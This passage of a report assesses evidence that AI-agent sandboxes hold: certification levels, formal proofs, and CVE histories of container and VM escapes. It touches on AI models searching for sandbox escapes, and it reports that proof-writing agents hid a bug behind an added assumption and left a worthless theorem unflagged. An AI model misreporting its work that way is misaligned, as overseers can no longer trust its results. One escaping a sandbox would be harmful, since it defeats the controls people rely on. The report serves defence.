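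A protection profile is a reusable set of such statements for a whole type of product, such as operating systems or firewalls. A government or a group of buyers usually writes it, and a developer can design a security target to conform to it. Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, noted that profiles were optional, required a lot of work from independent groups and had not caught on as the scheme's founders probably expected.

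The scheme grades the evaluation itself on seven evaluation assurance levels, or EALs:

- EAL1: functionally tested
- EAL2: structurally tested
- EAL3: methodically tested and checked
- EAL4: methodically designed, tested and reviewed
- EAL5: semiformally designed and tested
- EAL6: semiformally verified design and tested
- EAL7: formally verified design and tested

Every EAL name describes work that developers and evaluators did, without referring to an attacker or a security function. When asked on a mailing list how EAL3 and EAL4 differ, Jonathan Shapiro, an operating-system researcher at Johns Hopkins University, explained that the protection profile specifies what the product must do and the EAL specifies only the assurance (Shapiro, 2002, *Windows 2000 declared secure*).

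An EAL means little without the security target. In principle, the developer of an agent runtime could write a security target that covered only the audit log, obtain EAL4 for it and truthfully report that its runtime had an EAL4 certificate. A customer could not learn from that certificate whether an agent could escape the sandbox.

### Windows 2000 at EAL4

In October 2002, Microsoft announced that Windows 2000 had received an EAL4 certificate, and it "heavily touted" the result, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003). The evaluators used the Controlled Access Protection Profile, which carried the Orange Book's C2 requirements into Common Criteria. That profile assumed a well-managed community of non-hostile users. It required protection against accidental or casual attempts to break the system's security, but not against determined attacks by hostile,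 well-funded people.

Shapiro's *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* criticized the certificate on two grounds. One was its assumption about users. METU OpenCourseWare's *Data Protection and Security* reproduces his plain-English version of that assumption, which advised customers not to connect the system to the internet, run email or install software from any developer they did not trust completely. Few customers used Windows that way, so the evaluation could be correct and still have no bearing on the attacks most of them faced.

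He also objected to the level, writing that an EAL4 rating means a lot of paperwork about how the developer produced the software but "says absolutely nothing about the quality of the software itself". Evaluators made no quantitative measurements of the software and inspected almost none of the code. He compared buying such a product to buying a house without an inspection.

That comparison is a little unfair, because an EAL4 evaluation includes an independent search for vulnerabilities and some penetration testing. A better development process should also lead to fewer mistakes on average. But Shapiro was right that the level does not measure how secure the finished software is. Two companies can follow the same process, produce equally complete documents and ship software with very different numbers of exploitable flaws.

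Defenders of the certificate could reply that the profile was public and stated its assumptions, which is how Shapiro could quote them. Jarvis blamed the readers, who he thought often misunderstood and overstated what an EAL implies about a product's security. On this view, the scheme did its job by recording exactly what the evaluators examined and under which assumptions, and customers who ignored the document were themselves to blame.

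The reply is a good defence of the evaluators but a weaker defence of the level as a way to inform buyers, because a buyer who has to read and interpret the profile loses most of the benefit of a single grade. The profile's wording did not help much either, since it described the risk in its environment as "moderate", a word Shapiro called very unfortunate. He saw a form of grade inflation in the scheme. He thought its supporters modestly exaggerated how effective the levels were because they feared people would think assurance impossibly difficult.

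In the same discussion, Shapiro and another participant, Adam Shostack, both treated EAL4 as a measure of strength, as businesses did. Shapiro said it was nowhere near good enough for serious commercial use. Shostack objected that people did consider it good enough for serious deployment. Shapiro agreed, but said experience had proved those people wrong, because attackers routinely broke into such systems.

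In the NT and Windows 2000 cases, the evaluators recorded the version, the configuration and the assumed users, but the claim that reached customers left out at least one of these. Publishing the limits somewhere was not enough to keep them attached to the claim. The cases all involve one company, so they can't show how common the problem was. It is easy to shorten "EAL4 under this profile, assuming non-hostile users" to "EAL4 certified", and the shorter version makes the product sound stronger.

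### Scoring an attack

Vulnerability analysis is the part of a Common Criteria evaluation that comes closest to measuring strength. It has five levels of its own, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. The evaluators look for ways to defeat the product, try the promising ones and estimate what each would require of an attacker. They express this estimate as an attack potential, which the methodology in Common Criteria (2022) defines as the sum of points for five factors.

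| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find and exploit the weakness | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 2 for two weeks and 4 for a month; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for two to six months; 19 beyond that |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
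| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

Developers share "restricted" knowledge under a non-disclosure agreement, and only a few individuals have "critical" knowledge. The window of opportunity reflects how long the attacker needs access to the product, or how many copies they need. If the attacker can't get enough access, the evaluators treat the attack as impossible in that setting.

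They then compare the total for each successful attack with the following bands. The easiest one decides the outcome.

| Points for the easiest successful attack | Attack potential | Levels the product can meet |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.1 and 2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.1 to 3 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.1 to 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | AVA_VAN.1 to 5 |

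In a worked example from the methodology, an attacker who can make 60 guesses an hour needs about 42 hours on average to find a four-digit access code. The attack needs no expertise, inside knowledge or special equipment, so it scores a single point.

A product can pass even if the evaluators know a way to defeat it. At AVA_VAN.4, for example, an attack rated at 22 points does not cause a failure. The evaluators record it as a residual vulnerability, meaning one beyond the reach of the attacker they have assumed. The certified level therefore indicates roughly which attackers could still break the product.

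The bands also help show what EAL4 requires, since in the current edition it includes AVA_VAN.3. An attack that takes a month of work by one expert, using public information, unlimited access to a copy of the product and some specialised tools, scores 4 + 6 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 14 points. A product can be vulnerable to this attack and still meet AVA_VAN.3.

The numbers are conventions. According to the methodology, they are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for a particular technology. Under the same methodology, several weaknesses together may justify a lower rating than each would alone, because one can make another easier to exploit. The five factors are still a useful checklist for anyone who claims that a sandbox will hold against "a skilled attacker", since that phrase leaves out how skilled the attacker is, how much time they have and what they know.

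### When the attacker gets faster

Time carries up to 19 points, more than any other factor, and is also where an AI system could change a rating most. The product and attack in the following example are invented.

Suppose evaluators have found one way to break out of a sandbox whose source code is published. A human expert would need three months and specialised attack programs to find and exploit the flaw. Later, an AI system cuts the time to two weeks. In the last column, it also lets a proficient person do the work instead of an expert.

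| Factor | Human expert | AI shortens the time | AI also lowers the expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Expertise | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | **20** | **12** | **9** |
| Attack potential | High | Enhanced-Basic | Basic |
| Highest level the product can meet | AVA_VAN.4 | AVA_VAN.2 | None |

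The sandbox is the same in all three columns. Changing only the time lowers its rating by two bands, and lowering the expertise as well puts it below the bottom of the scale. A certificate issued before the AI system existed would still list AVA_VAN.4.

An evaluator might argue that the AI system itself should count as equipment. The methodology counts hundreds of linked PCs as specialised equipment, so a large amount of computing power for an AI system could reasonably count as bespoke. That classification alone would raise the second total from 12 to 15 points, which is Moderate, so the rating would fall by one band instead of two. The score also depends on elapsed time rather than total effort, so an attacker who runs many copies of an AI system in parallel can lower it without doing less work.

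Common Criteria has a rule for cases where new technology may have weakened a rating. When evaluators assess a product built from already evaluated components, they can normally skip weaknesses that were public before the earlier evaluation, but they must look again if an attack has clearly become much easier, for example through new technology. This rule applies only during a new evaluation, so a customer holding an old certificate has to consider how the time estimates would look now.

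### Profiles in the US, two grades in the EU

The US scheme no longer relies on EALs. The National Information Assurance Partnership, the government body that runs it, now evaluates products against approved protection profiles, each with tests specific to that type of product. It switched because the old evaluations were slow and required a lot of paperwork, and their results depended too much on the laboratory and on what each developer had chosen to claim. Buyers could not reliably compare two products with the same EAL. Products evaluated against the same profile are at least held to the same claims and tests.

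This reverses what Jarvis described in 2004, when profiles were optional. One drawback is that a certificate can only be as demanding as its profile, as Windows 2000 had already shown. Another is that a new type of product can't be certified until someone writes a profile for it.

The EU's EUCC is the first European cybersecurity certification scheme, according to Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro (2026), and builds on Common Criteria. It groups the five levels of vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) into two grades. The original regulation, on EUR-Lex, assigns levels 1 and 2 to "substantial" and levels 3, 4 and 5 to "high". In the consolidated regulation, also on EUR-Lex (2025), an AVA_VAN level indicates "the degree of cybersecurity evaluation activities" that evaluators carried out to determine resistance. That definition still refers to effort, although evaluators now test against a defined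 attacker.

The grade "high" is easy to confuse with High attack potential. A product at AVA_VAN.3 qualifies for a "high" certificate, but it only has to withstand attackers of Enhanced-Basic potential. The expert with a month and specialised tools, rated at 14 points, could defeat it. Only AVA_VAN.5 requires resistance to attackers of High potential. A company that advertises "EU certified, assurance level high" without the AVA_VAN number would be omitting the more informative part of the result. In the invented example, the sandbox would have qualified for "high" against the human expert, but only for "substantial" once the AI system had shortened the work.

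Product updates are another difficulty, because a certificate applies to a particular version and developers of agent tools release new versions far more often than evaluators could repeat months of work. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) amended the EUCC's rules on keeping a certificate valid as a product changes (assurance continuity) and on certifying a series of related products.

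### A certified hypervisor

Hypervisors, which strong agent sandboxes rely on, can be evaluated at the top level. In 2025, Google announced that pKVM, Android's hypervisor, had achieved level 5 of SESIP, an evaluation method for connected devices that builds on Common Criteria. Google's *Android’s pKVM Becomes First Globally Certified Software* calls pKVM the first software security system for mass-market consumer electronics to reach that level. The testing company DEKRA carried out the evaluation.

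SESIP level 5 includes AVA_VAN.5. SecurityWeek quotes Google as saying that a system at this level should resist attackers who are highly skilled, well funded and possibly equipped with inside knowledge and access. Such attackers are a far stronger adversary than the casual, non-hostile user of the Windows 2000 profile. Because Google described them in the announcement, readers can understand what the certificate means much better than they could from "EAL4 certified".

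The evaluators certified pKVM, but Google and SecurityWeek still made broader claims. Google wrote that "Android is now positioned to securely support" a new generation of sensitive workloads, and SecurityWeek told readers that the certification makes their personal data more secure. Unless the evaluation led Google to fix something, the certification did not change the software and only gave people better grounds for trusting a hypervisor that was already on their phones.

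This certificate would count as evidence for an agent sandbox only if its security target included protecting the host from what runs inside a virtual machine. SecurityWeek describes pKVM as keeping sensitive data safe even if the operating system is compromised, so the main concern is to protect the virtual machine's contents from the host. A hypervisor can do both. The certificate would not transfer to Firecracker, Docker's virtual machine monitor or any other hypervisor. Even on pKVM, a developer would need separate evidence about the shared folders, credentials and network proxy the agent uses.

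## Mathematical proof of isolation

Unlike a test, a mathematical proof can show that a program has no flaw of a certain kind, whatever input it receives, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. The top evaluation levels, Orange Book class A1 and EAL7, require a formally verified design. Since 2009, researchers have gone further and proved properties of kernel code itself.

A proof of isolation starts from a specification, which describes in formal logic what the code may do. Someone then writes an argument that the code never does anything else, and a program called a proof assistant checks every step. The checking is very reliable, but the specification can still be wrong, or the proof can assume something false about the machine, so a buyer should ask about the specification and the assumptions first.

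### What the seL4 team proved

seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel reduced to a few basic services such as memory protection and communication between programs. It controls access through capabilities, tokens that each give a program certain rights over one object. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, put the size of the project at 8,700 lines of C, about 200,000 lines of proof and some 20 person-years of proof work. That is about 23 lines of proof for every line of C.

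The team used a method called refinement. It wrote an abstract specification of the kernel and defined which states of the C program match which states of the specification. It then proved that, for every operation, if states *c* and *a* match and the code can move from *c* to *c′*, the specification allows a move from *a* to some *a′* that matches *c′*. If the starting states also match, every possible run of the code corresponds to a run the specification allows. So if the specification never lets one program write to another's memory without permission, the code doesn't either.

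Much of the work goes into proving invariants, facts that are true at the start and that every operation preserves. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reproduces a small example about swapping two capabilities. If the kernel's memory contains no dangling pointers (references to objects that no longer exist) before the swap, it contains none afterwards. Theorems like this one rule out dangling pointers, which attackers can use to take over a kernel.

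In 2009, the team had proved only functional correctness, meaning that the C code does what the specification describes and nothing more. This did not show that the specification was secure, and the original paper, *seL4*, also assumed a correct compiler. The team later added three results:

- Integrity: a program can't change data without authorization.
- Confidentiality: a program can't learn information from other programs without authorization. NICTA (2013), the Australian institute where the team worked, called its information-flow result the first such theorem for a general-purpose kernel.
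- Binary correctness: the compiled machine code behaves as the C code does, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

Confidentiality is the hardest of these to define. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains the usual definition, noninterference, with two machines that each have one public and one private register. If the public registers match, an observer who sees only those can't tell the machines apart. Noninterference requires that if two states look the same to the observer, they still look the same after each step. A program that sets the public register to 1 only for certain private values breaks this rule, because the observer can infer something about the private value.

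Not every seL4 proof applies to every processor. Proofcraft (2026), a company that extends the proofs, did not finish the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm until August 2026. In June it completed the first functional-correctness proof for seL4's mixed-criticality version, which so far covers only RISC-V processors. A developer who advertises "the verified seL4 kernel" should therefore name the processor, the configuration and the property proved.

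### What the seL4 proof assumes

*What the Proofs Assume*, published by the seL4 team, lists the assumptions behind the kernel's proofs. Any of these assumptions could fail to hold without contradicting the proofs.

| Assumption | What the proof leaves out |
|---|---|
| The assembly code is correct | About 340 lines on Arm, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel |
| The hardware works as the model predicts | Faulty or tampered chips, and chips running outside their operating conditions |
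| The kernel manages caches and address translation correctly | Mistakes such as leaving an outdated translation in use |
| The boot code sets the kernel up correctly | About 1,200 lines that run before the proof begins |
| The team identified every condition that the kernel's own memory accesses must meet | A condition the team missed, which the proof assistant would not catch |
| Devices that access memory directly (DMA) are absent or well behaved | A disk or network card, or its driver, that overwrites the kernel |
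| The hardware model includes every channel that can carry information (confidentiality only) | Timing channels |

The team acknowledges that the last assumption is false. Its confidentiality proof covers the kernel's storage channels, in Lampson's sense, but not timing leaks.

According to seL4's page on the proofs, integrity also requires that whoever configures the system not give isolated components write access to each other. Confidentiality holds between the kernel's scheduling domains, not between every pair of threads. Some versions of the kernel are unverified, including the multicore version and the one that uses Intel's virtualization hardware. A developer who ran each agent in a virtual machine on seL4 and an Intel processor would be relying on unverified code in which developers have found defects.

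These conditions can make a verified system awkward to use. Until 2026, the information-flow proof required a schedule that fixed each domain's amount of time for as long as the system ran. Proofcraft has since proved a version that can switch between schedules, so a virtual machine can have longer turns while it starts up.

### Spectre and Meltdown

In January 2018, researchers disclosed two families of processor flaws, Meltdown and Spectre. To save time, modern processors run instructions before checking whether the program needs them or has permission to run them. If they shouldn't have run, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in the cache, a small, fast store of recently used data.

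Those traces affect timing. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) explains that a program can tell that another program has used part of the cache because its own access to memory becomes slow. Meltdown let an ordinary program use such timing differences to read the kernel's memory on affected processors. Spectre let an attacker trick another program into leaking its own data in a similar way.

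Both attacks used a channel that the hardware model doesn't include, so neither disproved a theorem about seL4. The C code still matched its specification, and the processor still discarded the forbidden results, as the model predicts. The attacks also only read data, so they didn't contradict the integrity proof. But a customer with an affected processor could have had a secret stolen even though the confidentiality proof was correct.

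"Proved confidential" is an overclaim unless it is accompanied by a statement that the proof excludes timing channels. Researchers are now extending the seL4 proofs to cover time protection, in which the kernel controls timing effects as well as access to memory. Even a complete proof would hold only on processors that let the kernel clear the relevant hardware state, and some do not.

### AWS's Nitro Isolation Engine

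Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses formal proof in a cloud product that customers can rent. Its Nitro Isolation Engine is a small component of the hypervisor on servers with AWS's Graviton5 processor. The rest of the hypervisor still controls which virtual machines are created and when they run, but it can't access their memory directly. It has to send requests to the engine, which checks each one.

Li, Li and colleagues (2021) had used a similar division in *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor*. They split KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, into a small core and a set of untrusted services, so that they could prove security properties of the whole by verifying only the core. AWS wrote its engine for verification from the start, in a restricted form of the programming language Rust.

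Becker, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Nitro Isolation Engine: Formally Verifying a Production Hypervisor*, describe about 330,000 lines of models and proofs, which establish functional correctness, confidentiality and integrity. The proofs also show that the verified code always finishes and has no memory errors. They currently cover:

- the core requests for managing virtual machines
- power management for virtual machines and various utility requests
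- part of the handling of aborts, which occur when, for example, a program makes an invalid memory access

The researchers have not yet covered the management of PCI devices or the virtual interrupt controller. An earlier announcement, *Nitro Isolation Engine*, sounded broader. In it, Mulligan (2025) told other researchers that the engine "behaves as specified for all operations" and listed abort handling without qualification. Mulligan may have meant all the operations that AWS had specified, but few readers would have understood it that way.

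Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* calls Nitro "the first formally verified cloud hypervisor". It later limits the verification to requests for starting, running and removing a virtual machine, and lists the Rust compiler and the hardware among the assumptions. The proof covers one component rather than the whole hypervisor, but all access to customers' data goes through that component, so the evidence supports this claim much better than pKVM's certificate supported the "Android is now positioned" claim.

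Press reports dropped more of the conditions. SiliconANGLE (2025) wrote that formal verification ensures "mathematical certainty that workloads are isolated from each other and AWS operators", leaving out the assumptions, the list of covered operations and the exclusion for timing. InfoQ's *AWS Graviton5 Reaches General Availability with 192 Cores* (2026) was a little more careful and called it the first formally verified "hypervisor isolation" in a production cloud. Nothing the researchers wrote would support a word like "unhackable".

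AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* explains that the company deals with side channels separately, by limiting the hardware that customers share. That may work well, but it is a design argument and lacks the proof's certainty. Outsiders also can't yet routinely check the proof, though Saidi writes that AWS plans to make the code and proofs available to third parties for inspection.

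InfoQ reports that AWS markets Graviton5 for AI agents. For an agent running there, the proof covers the boundary between rented virtual machines. It doesn't cover whether agents that a company runs in containers on one virtual machine can interfere with each other, or what an agent does with credentials the company has given it.

### Firecracker and WebAssembly

AWS's other well-known isolation product, Firecracker, has much narrower proofs. Its developers use Kani, a tool that checks every behaviour of a piece of Rust code up to a set limit, on two parts of Firecracker. These are the rate limiter, which stops one microVM from taking too much disk or network capacity, and the queues that carry requests between a microVM and its virtual devices. The checks can rule out particular errors in those parts, but they don't establish that a microVM is isolated, because that also depends on the rest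 of Firecracker and on KVM. The proof by Li and colleagues covers their own restructured version of KVM, so it doesn't establish this either.

WebAssembly is a portable format for programs. A WebAssembly program should be able to use only the memory assigned to it, but a mistake in the compiler can let it reach other memory. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built vWasm, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that the programs it produces stay within their own memory. Another research system, WaVe, has proofs about the runtime functions that programs use to request host resources, such as files and network connections. A developer who wanted both guarantees would need to show that they still hold when the two systems are combined. Neither proof applies to a runtime that uses a different compiler or different functions. WebAssembly, like other language-level isolation, is also poorly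 suited to agents that need a full command line.

### Proofs written by AI systems

Twenty person-years is too much work for most developers of agent tools, so the effort a proof requires largely determines who can use one. That effort has fallen sharply since late 2025.

Early results on seL4 were mixed. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model that proved 51.67% of 660 important seL4 theorems. The previous best was 27.06%, on a different selection of theorems. In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, two leading models of the time, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, failed to prove the theorem about swapping capabilities. Newer models inside coding agents do far better. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that Claude Code, with no special training in proof, outperformed purpose-built systems when given whole lemmas.

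The best evidence on isolation code comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Kaashoek and Zeldovich used Claude Code to verify xv6, a Unix-like teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly (*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, 2026). The project took 102 days, which is little more than half a person-year even if both researchers worked on nothing else. Subscriptions cost less than $3,000, and the project also used rented computers.

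The comparison with seL4 is not exact. Kaashoek and Zeldovich are experts in operating systems and could build on years of research that the seL4 team didn't have. They also wrote about 160,000 words of prompts and designed many of the abstractions themselves. But their proof covers boot code, assembly, address translation and DMA, all of which seL4 assumes to some extent, and it also covers several processor cores. It doesn't cover confidentiality between processes, so one process might still leak data to another.

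One part of the proof covers a sandbox for running unverified programs. A program in the sandbox can't corrupt the kernel or change any file, except through files that were already open when it started. It keeps access to the screen and could print a fake command prompt, so the theorem allows any output until the next restart. The theorem lists the permitted channels and drops the guarantees they would undermine, which few product descriptions do.

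The work found ten bugs in a kernel that people had used and studied for years. With one of them, the processor could run leftover instructions from an earlier process after a new program had started.

AI agents also made mistakes that a proof assistant can't catch. One agent added a new assumption that hid a bug. Another project file described a theorem about crash recovery that was worthless because it assumed a fresh disk after every restart. The agents had recorded the problem in a long document, but the researchers noticed it only when they asked whether the work was finished. A proof assistant checks only that a theorem follows from its assumptions, so people still have to read both.

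Anyone proving isolation also has to check the proof's assumptions against real machines. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 tests on an emulator, a simulated processor and a physical board, and found 35 differences from their hardware model. For instance, their disk model carried out requests in order, but the emulated disk sometimes did not. They corrected the disk model and revised the affected proofs.

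Reducing the work of proof may matter even more for maintenance, because a proof, like a certificate, applies to one version. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated their proofs for 26 new versions of xv6, and the median update took 35 minutes of agent time. For security software outside isolation, *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports supervision costs 20 to 40 times lower than for comparable verification by hand, although the prover missed some defects that only testing or human review found. AI has therefore reduced the work of proving isolation code, at least for experts working on a small kernel, but nobody has yet shown the same for a production hypervisor.

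### Whether proofs cover enough

Critics can point out that most of what goes wrong with an agent happens outside the verified code. An agent can do harm by editing a Git hook or misusing a login, without exploiting a kernel flaw. Two people who work with verified software raise related concerns in the abstracts that seL4 (2026) published for its annual summit. Anjana Rajan warns that "local correctness does not translate to system reliability", and Martin Dehnel-Wild blames part of the field's slow progress on "a history of over-promising".

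Defenders reply that a proof removes whole classes of flaw, such as buffer overflows, from the code it covers. The seL4 team reports no functional-correctness defects in verified code since 2009, but it has found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code. The team is reporting on its own work, and a sound proof should prevent functional-correctness defects in the code it covers. Still, the contrast suggests that the remaining flaws are concentrated in unverified code.

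A proof also holds regardless of the attacker's skill. An AI system that finds flaws in days instead of months would lower a Common Criteria rating, but against a proven boundary it can only look for flaws in the proof's assumptions and the unverified code. A proof is therefore very useful to a developer worried about a capable model searching for a way out. It is much less useful to a developer whose agent has broad network access and a folder full of passwords, who should fix those first.

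The strongest claim a proof can support covers one property of one component in one configuration, and states the proof's assumptions. For seL4 on 64-bit Arm, that claim would be: "In a correctly set up system running the verified configuration, no program can learn another's data through the kernel's storage channels without authorization, provided that the compiled code matches the C code and that the hardware, assembly code, boot code and DMA devices behave as the proof assumes."

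## The public record of escapes and patches

Most agent sandboxes have neither a certificate nor a proof, but they all depend on software whose known flaws are public. The main list of these flaws is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, which gives each one a number such as CVE-2015-3456. An entry is good evidence that certain versions of a boundary had a flaw, but the lack of an entry is much weaker evidence that they had none.

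### Java, virtual machines and containers

Sun Microsystems released Java in 1996 with a sandbox for applets, small programs that a web browser downloaded and ran automatically. Sun promoted it as a safe way to run code from strangers. The boundary was inside the Java process. A component called the Security Manager checked requests for files and network connections, while Java's large library ran with full rights. Attackers repeatedly found library code that they could use to switch the checks off. In January 2013, the US government's computer emergency team advised people to disable Java in their browsers. Oracle, which had bought Sun, marked the Security Manager for removal in 2021 and permanently disabled it in 2025, explaining that few programs used it and that it took a lot of work to maintain.

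Virtual machines had a better reputation. During the 2000s, many administrators treated two virtual machines on one computer as if they were physically separate. In 2009, Kostya Kortchinsky of the security company Immunity demonstrated an attack in which a program inside a VMware virtual machine used a flaw in the virtual graphics card to run its own code on the host. In 2015, Jason Geffner of CrowdStrike disclosed VENOM, a flaw in the virtual floppy disk controller of QEMU, which several hypervisors used for their virtual devices. The flaw had been there since 2004, and removing the virtual floppy drive did not always help, because the faulty code could stay active. Neither attack defeated the processor's virtualization hardware.

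Docker advertised its containers as having the strongest default isolation in the industry, although engineers at Red Hat had been warning since 2014 that containers do not contain what runs inside them. In February 2019, researchers disclosed a flaw in runc, the program that Docker and most other container tools use to start containers. The flaw let a malicious container overwrite runc on the host and take control of the machine. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a later runc flaw, called Leaky Vessels, that left a reference to a host folder open to the container.

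Developers disclosed three more runc escapes in November 2025. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) connects them to flaws from 2019 and 2023 that involved the same kind of mistake in how runc sets up a container's special system folders. One of the 2023 flaws was an old one that had come back. The paper classes 13 of runc's 16 published flaws as escapes.

### Five agent sandboxes compared

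Andronchik and Lokhmakov's work, dated May 24, 2026, mainly compares five sandbox products for AI agents. They distinguish the product a customer installs from its engine, the software that enforces the boundary. They used six measures. Three came from tests they ran on one rented server with each product's default settings, and the other three came mostly from public code, security notices and release dates. One of the latter three is fuzzing, in which a program feeds software large numbers of malformed inputs to see what breaks.

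Their threat model covers a single organisation that runs hostile code on its own trusted machines, a category they take from a UK government notation for sandboxes. It excludes attacks between customers who share a machine, leaks through processor timing, attacks on the software that manages the sandboxes, and the use of unpublished flaws. They did not try to break out of any product.

| | gVisor | E2B, self-hosted | microsandbox | arrakis | Daytona, self-hosted |
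|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine | gVisor | Firecracker | libkrun | Cloud Hypervisor | runc |
| Class | Userspace kernel | MicroVM | MicroVM | MicroVM | Container |
| Attack surface: features used in past exploits that sandboxed code can reach, of 14 | 5 | 7 | 11 | 12 | 11 |
| Leakage: checks that revealed details of the host, of 28 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Hardening: further Linux protections that users can't add without changing the product's code, of 6 tested | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
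| CVE history: engine flaws in 24 months (escape-class in brackets) | 3 (0) | 2 (2) | 0 | 2 (1) | 4 (4) |
| Patching: engine version in May 2026 | Current | Unchanged for 399 days | Current | Unchanged for over 471 days | Current |
| Public fuzzing of the engine | Continuous | None | None | Tests written but not run | Two narrow tests |

Some of these figures are hard to compare. Microsandbox and Daytona both score 11 on attack surface, but code in Daytona's container reaches the features behind that score in the host's kernel. In microsandbox, most of them belong to the virtual machine's kernel, and an attacker who took over that kernel would still have to get through libkrun.

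Andronchik and Lokhmakov don't combine the six measures into an overall score, because users with different concerns would weight them differently. Daytona received every recent runc fix, but its code starts containers in a privileged mode that switches off several Linux protections. Arrakis has those protections available but wasn't receiving the fixes. An average would make both look middling and hide the problem a particular user needs to know about. The researchers assess escape resistance, leakage, hardening and patching separately. No product does well on all four, and only gVisor passes on escape without reservations.

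### Eleven flaws and 3,500

In the 24 months to May 20, 2026, the catalogue gained 11 entries for the five engines and about 3,500 for the Linux kernel. Kernel flaws matter most for containers, which share the kernel with the host.

Since 2024, the kernel's maintainers have given an entry to almost any bug fix that might affect security. Many of the 3,500 entries are for bugs in drivers that a sandboxed program can't reach, so they offer no way out of a container. The ratio of about 300 to 1 therefore exaggerates the difference in danger, though the engines are also far smaller programs.

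Andronchik and Lokhmakov put seven of the 11 engine flaws in their escape class, which includes flaws that could lead to an escape even if nobody has demonstrated one. Four of the seven were in runc. Cloud Hypervisor had its first such flaw, a memory error in the code for virtual disks. Its developers warned that an attacker could turn the error into a full escape, and they fixed it in version 52.0.

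Firecracker had two escape-class entries. One let a program overwrite files on the host through the jailer, the component that confines Firecracker itself. The other was in Firecracker's PCI transport, one of two ways to connect virtual devices. The study calls these Firecracker's first such entries, but its own history includes a buffer overflow from before 2021 that Andronchik and Lokhmakov class as a potential escape.

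The label also makes the PCI flaw sound more general than it was. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), the PCI transport is off unless someone enables it, and the default transport is unaffected. Running code on the host also requires full rights inside the virtual machine and further conditions, such as a custom kernel. AWS credits Anthropic with reporting the flaw.

### One kernel flaw, two products

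On April 29, 2026, the security company Theori disclosed Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that let an ordinary program alter the kernel's in-memory copies of files. The hosted services of Daytona and E2B were both potential targets, but they use different classes of isolation.

Daytona's hosted sandboxes shared the host's kernel. Daytona's *Security Update* (2026) reports that, before the fix, the company's engineers confirmed that code in a sandbox could use the flaw and, where customers shared a machine, alter cached files that other customers' sandboxes read. They found no escape to the host and no sign that anyone had attacked the service. The company says it fixed every affected machine within 12 hours.

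E2B gives each sandbox its own kernel. Srnka (2026) explains in *E2B Sandboxes Aren't Affected by Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431). Here's why* that an attacker would also have needed a Firecracker escape. E2B had left the faulty component out of its kernels too. Srnka is E2B's head of engineering and was promoting its product, but the explanation agrees with how microVMs work, and Daytona's own tests confirm the danger of sharing a kernel.

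Daytona was less direct about the risk in a shorter notice on its *Trust Center* (2026), where it called the path between customers "theoretical" although its engineers had confirmed that it worked. Three weeks after Copy Fail, Daytona advertised sandboxes with "complete isolation" and "a dedicated kernel" in the README for a release dated May 21, 2026. But the default installation that Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested that month reported the same kernel as its host, so the claim of a dedicated kernel was false for anyone who installed it that way.

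### An engine with no published flaws

libkrun, the engine of microsandbox, had no CVE entries. On a simple count it would come first, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov leave it unranked. Zero entries could mean that the code has no flaws, that nobody has searched for them, or that the developers fixed some without publishing an entry. They consider the first improbable for any program of real size and the second most likely, because they found neither fuzzing in libkrun's public code nor an academic study of it.

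Firecracker is only slightly larger than libkrun, at 85,000 lines of code against 72,000, but it has about 16 times as many GitHub stars, a rough measure of attention. More attention tends to produce more entries in the public record, so an engine with a few published and repaired flaws may be safer than one with none. Andronchik and Lokhmakov call libkrun's position the riskiest of the five for undiscovered flaws. That is a sensible judgment for a cautious buyer, but it isn't evidence that libkrun has more flaws than the others.

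A count can also be too low because a flaw is listed under another name. In March 2026, Moroney (2026) opened a ticket in Red Hat's bug tracker about a flaw in a file-archive library built into Fedora's libkrun package. The entry is for the library, so a search for "libkrun" could miss it, although such tickets don't establish that the package is vulnerable. A count of runc flaws would also leave out flaws in the code that products add. For example, CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-54319* lists a medium-severity flaw in how Daytona attached storage from the host.

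A flaw can survive for years even in a well-examined program. VENOM went unnoticed for 11 years. Copy Fail dates from a 2017 change, and the kernel that contained it has one of the most thorough public fuzzing programmes. "No known escapes" therefore means little unless the developer also says who searched, how and for how long.

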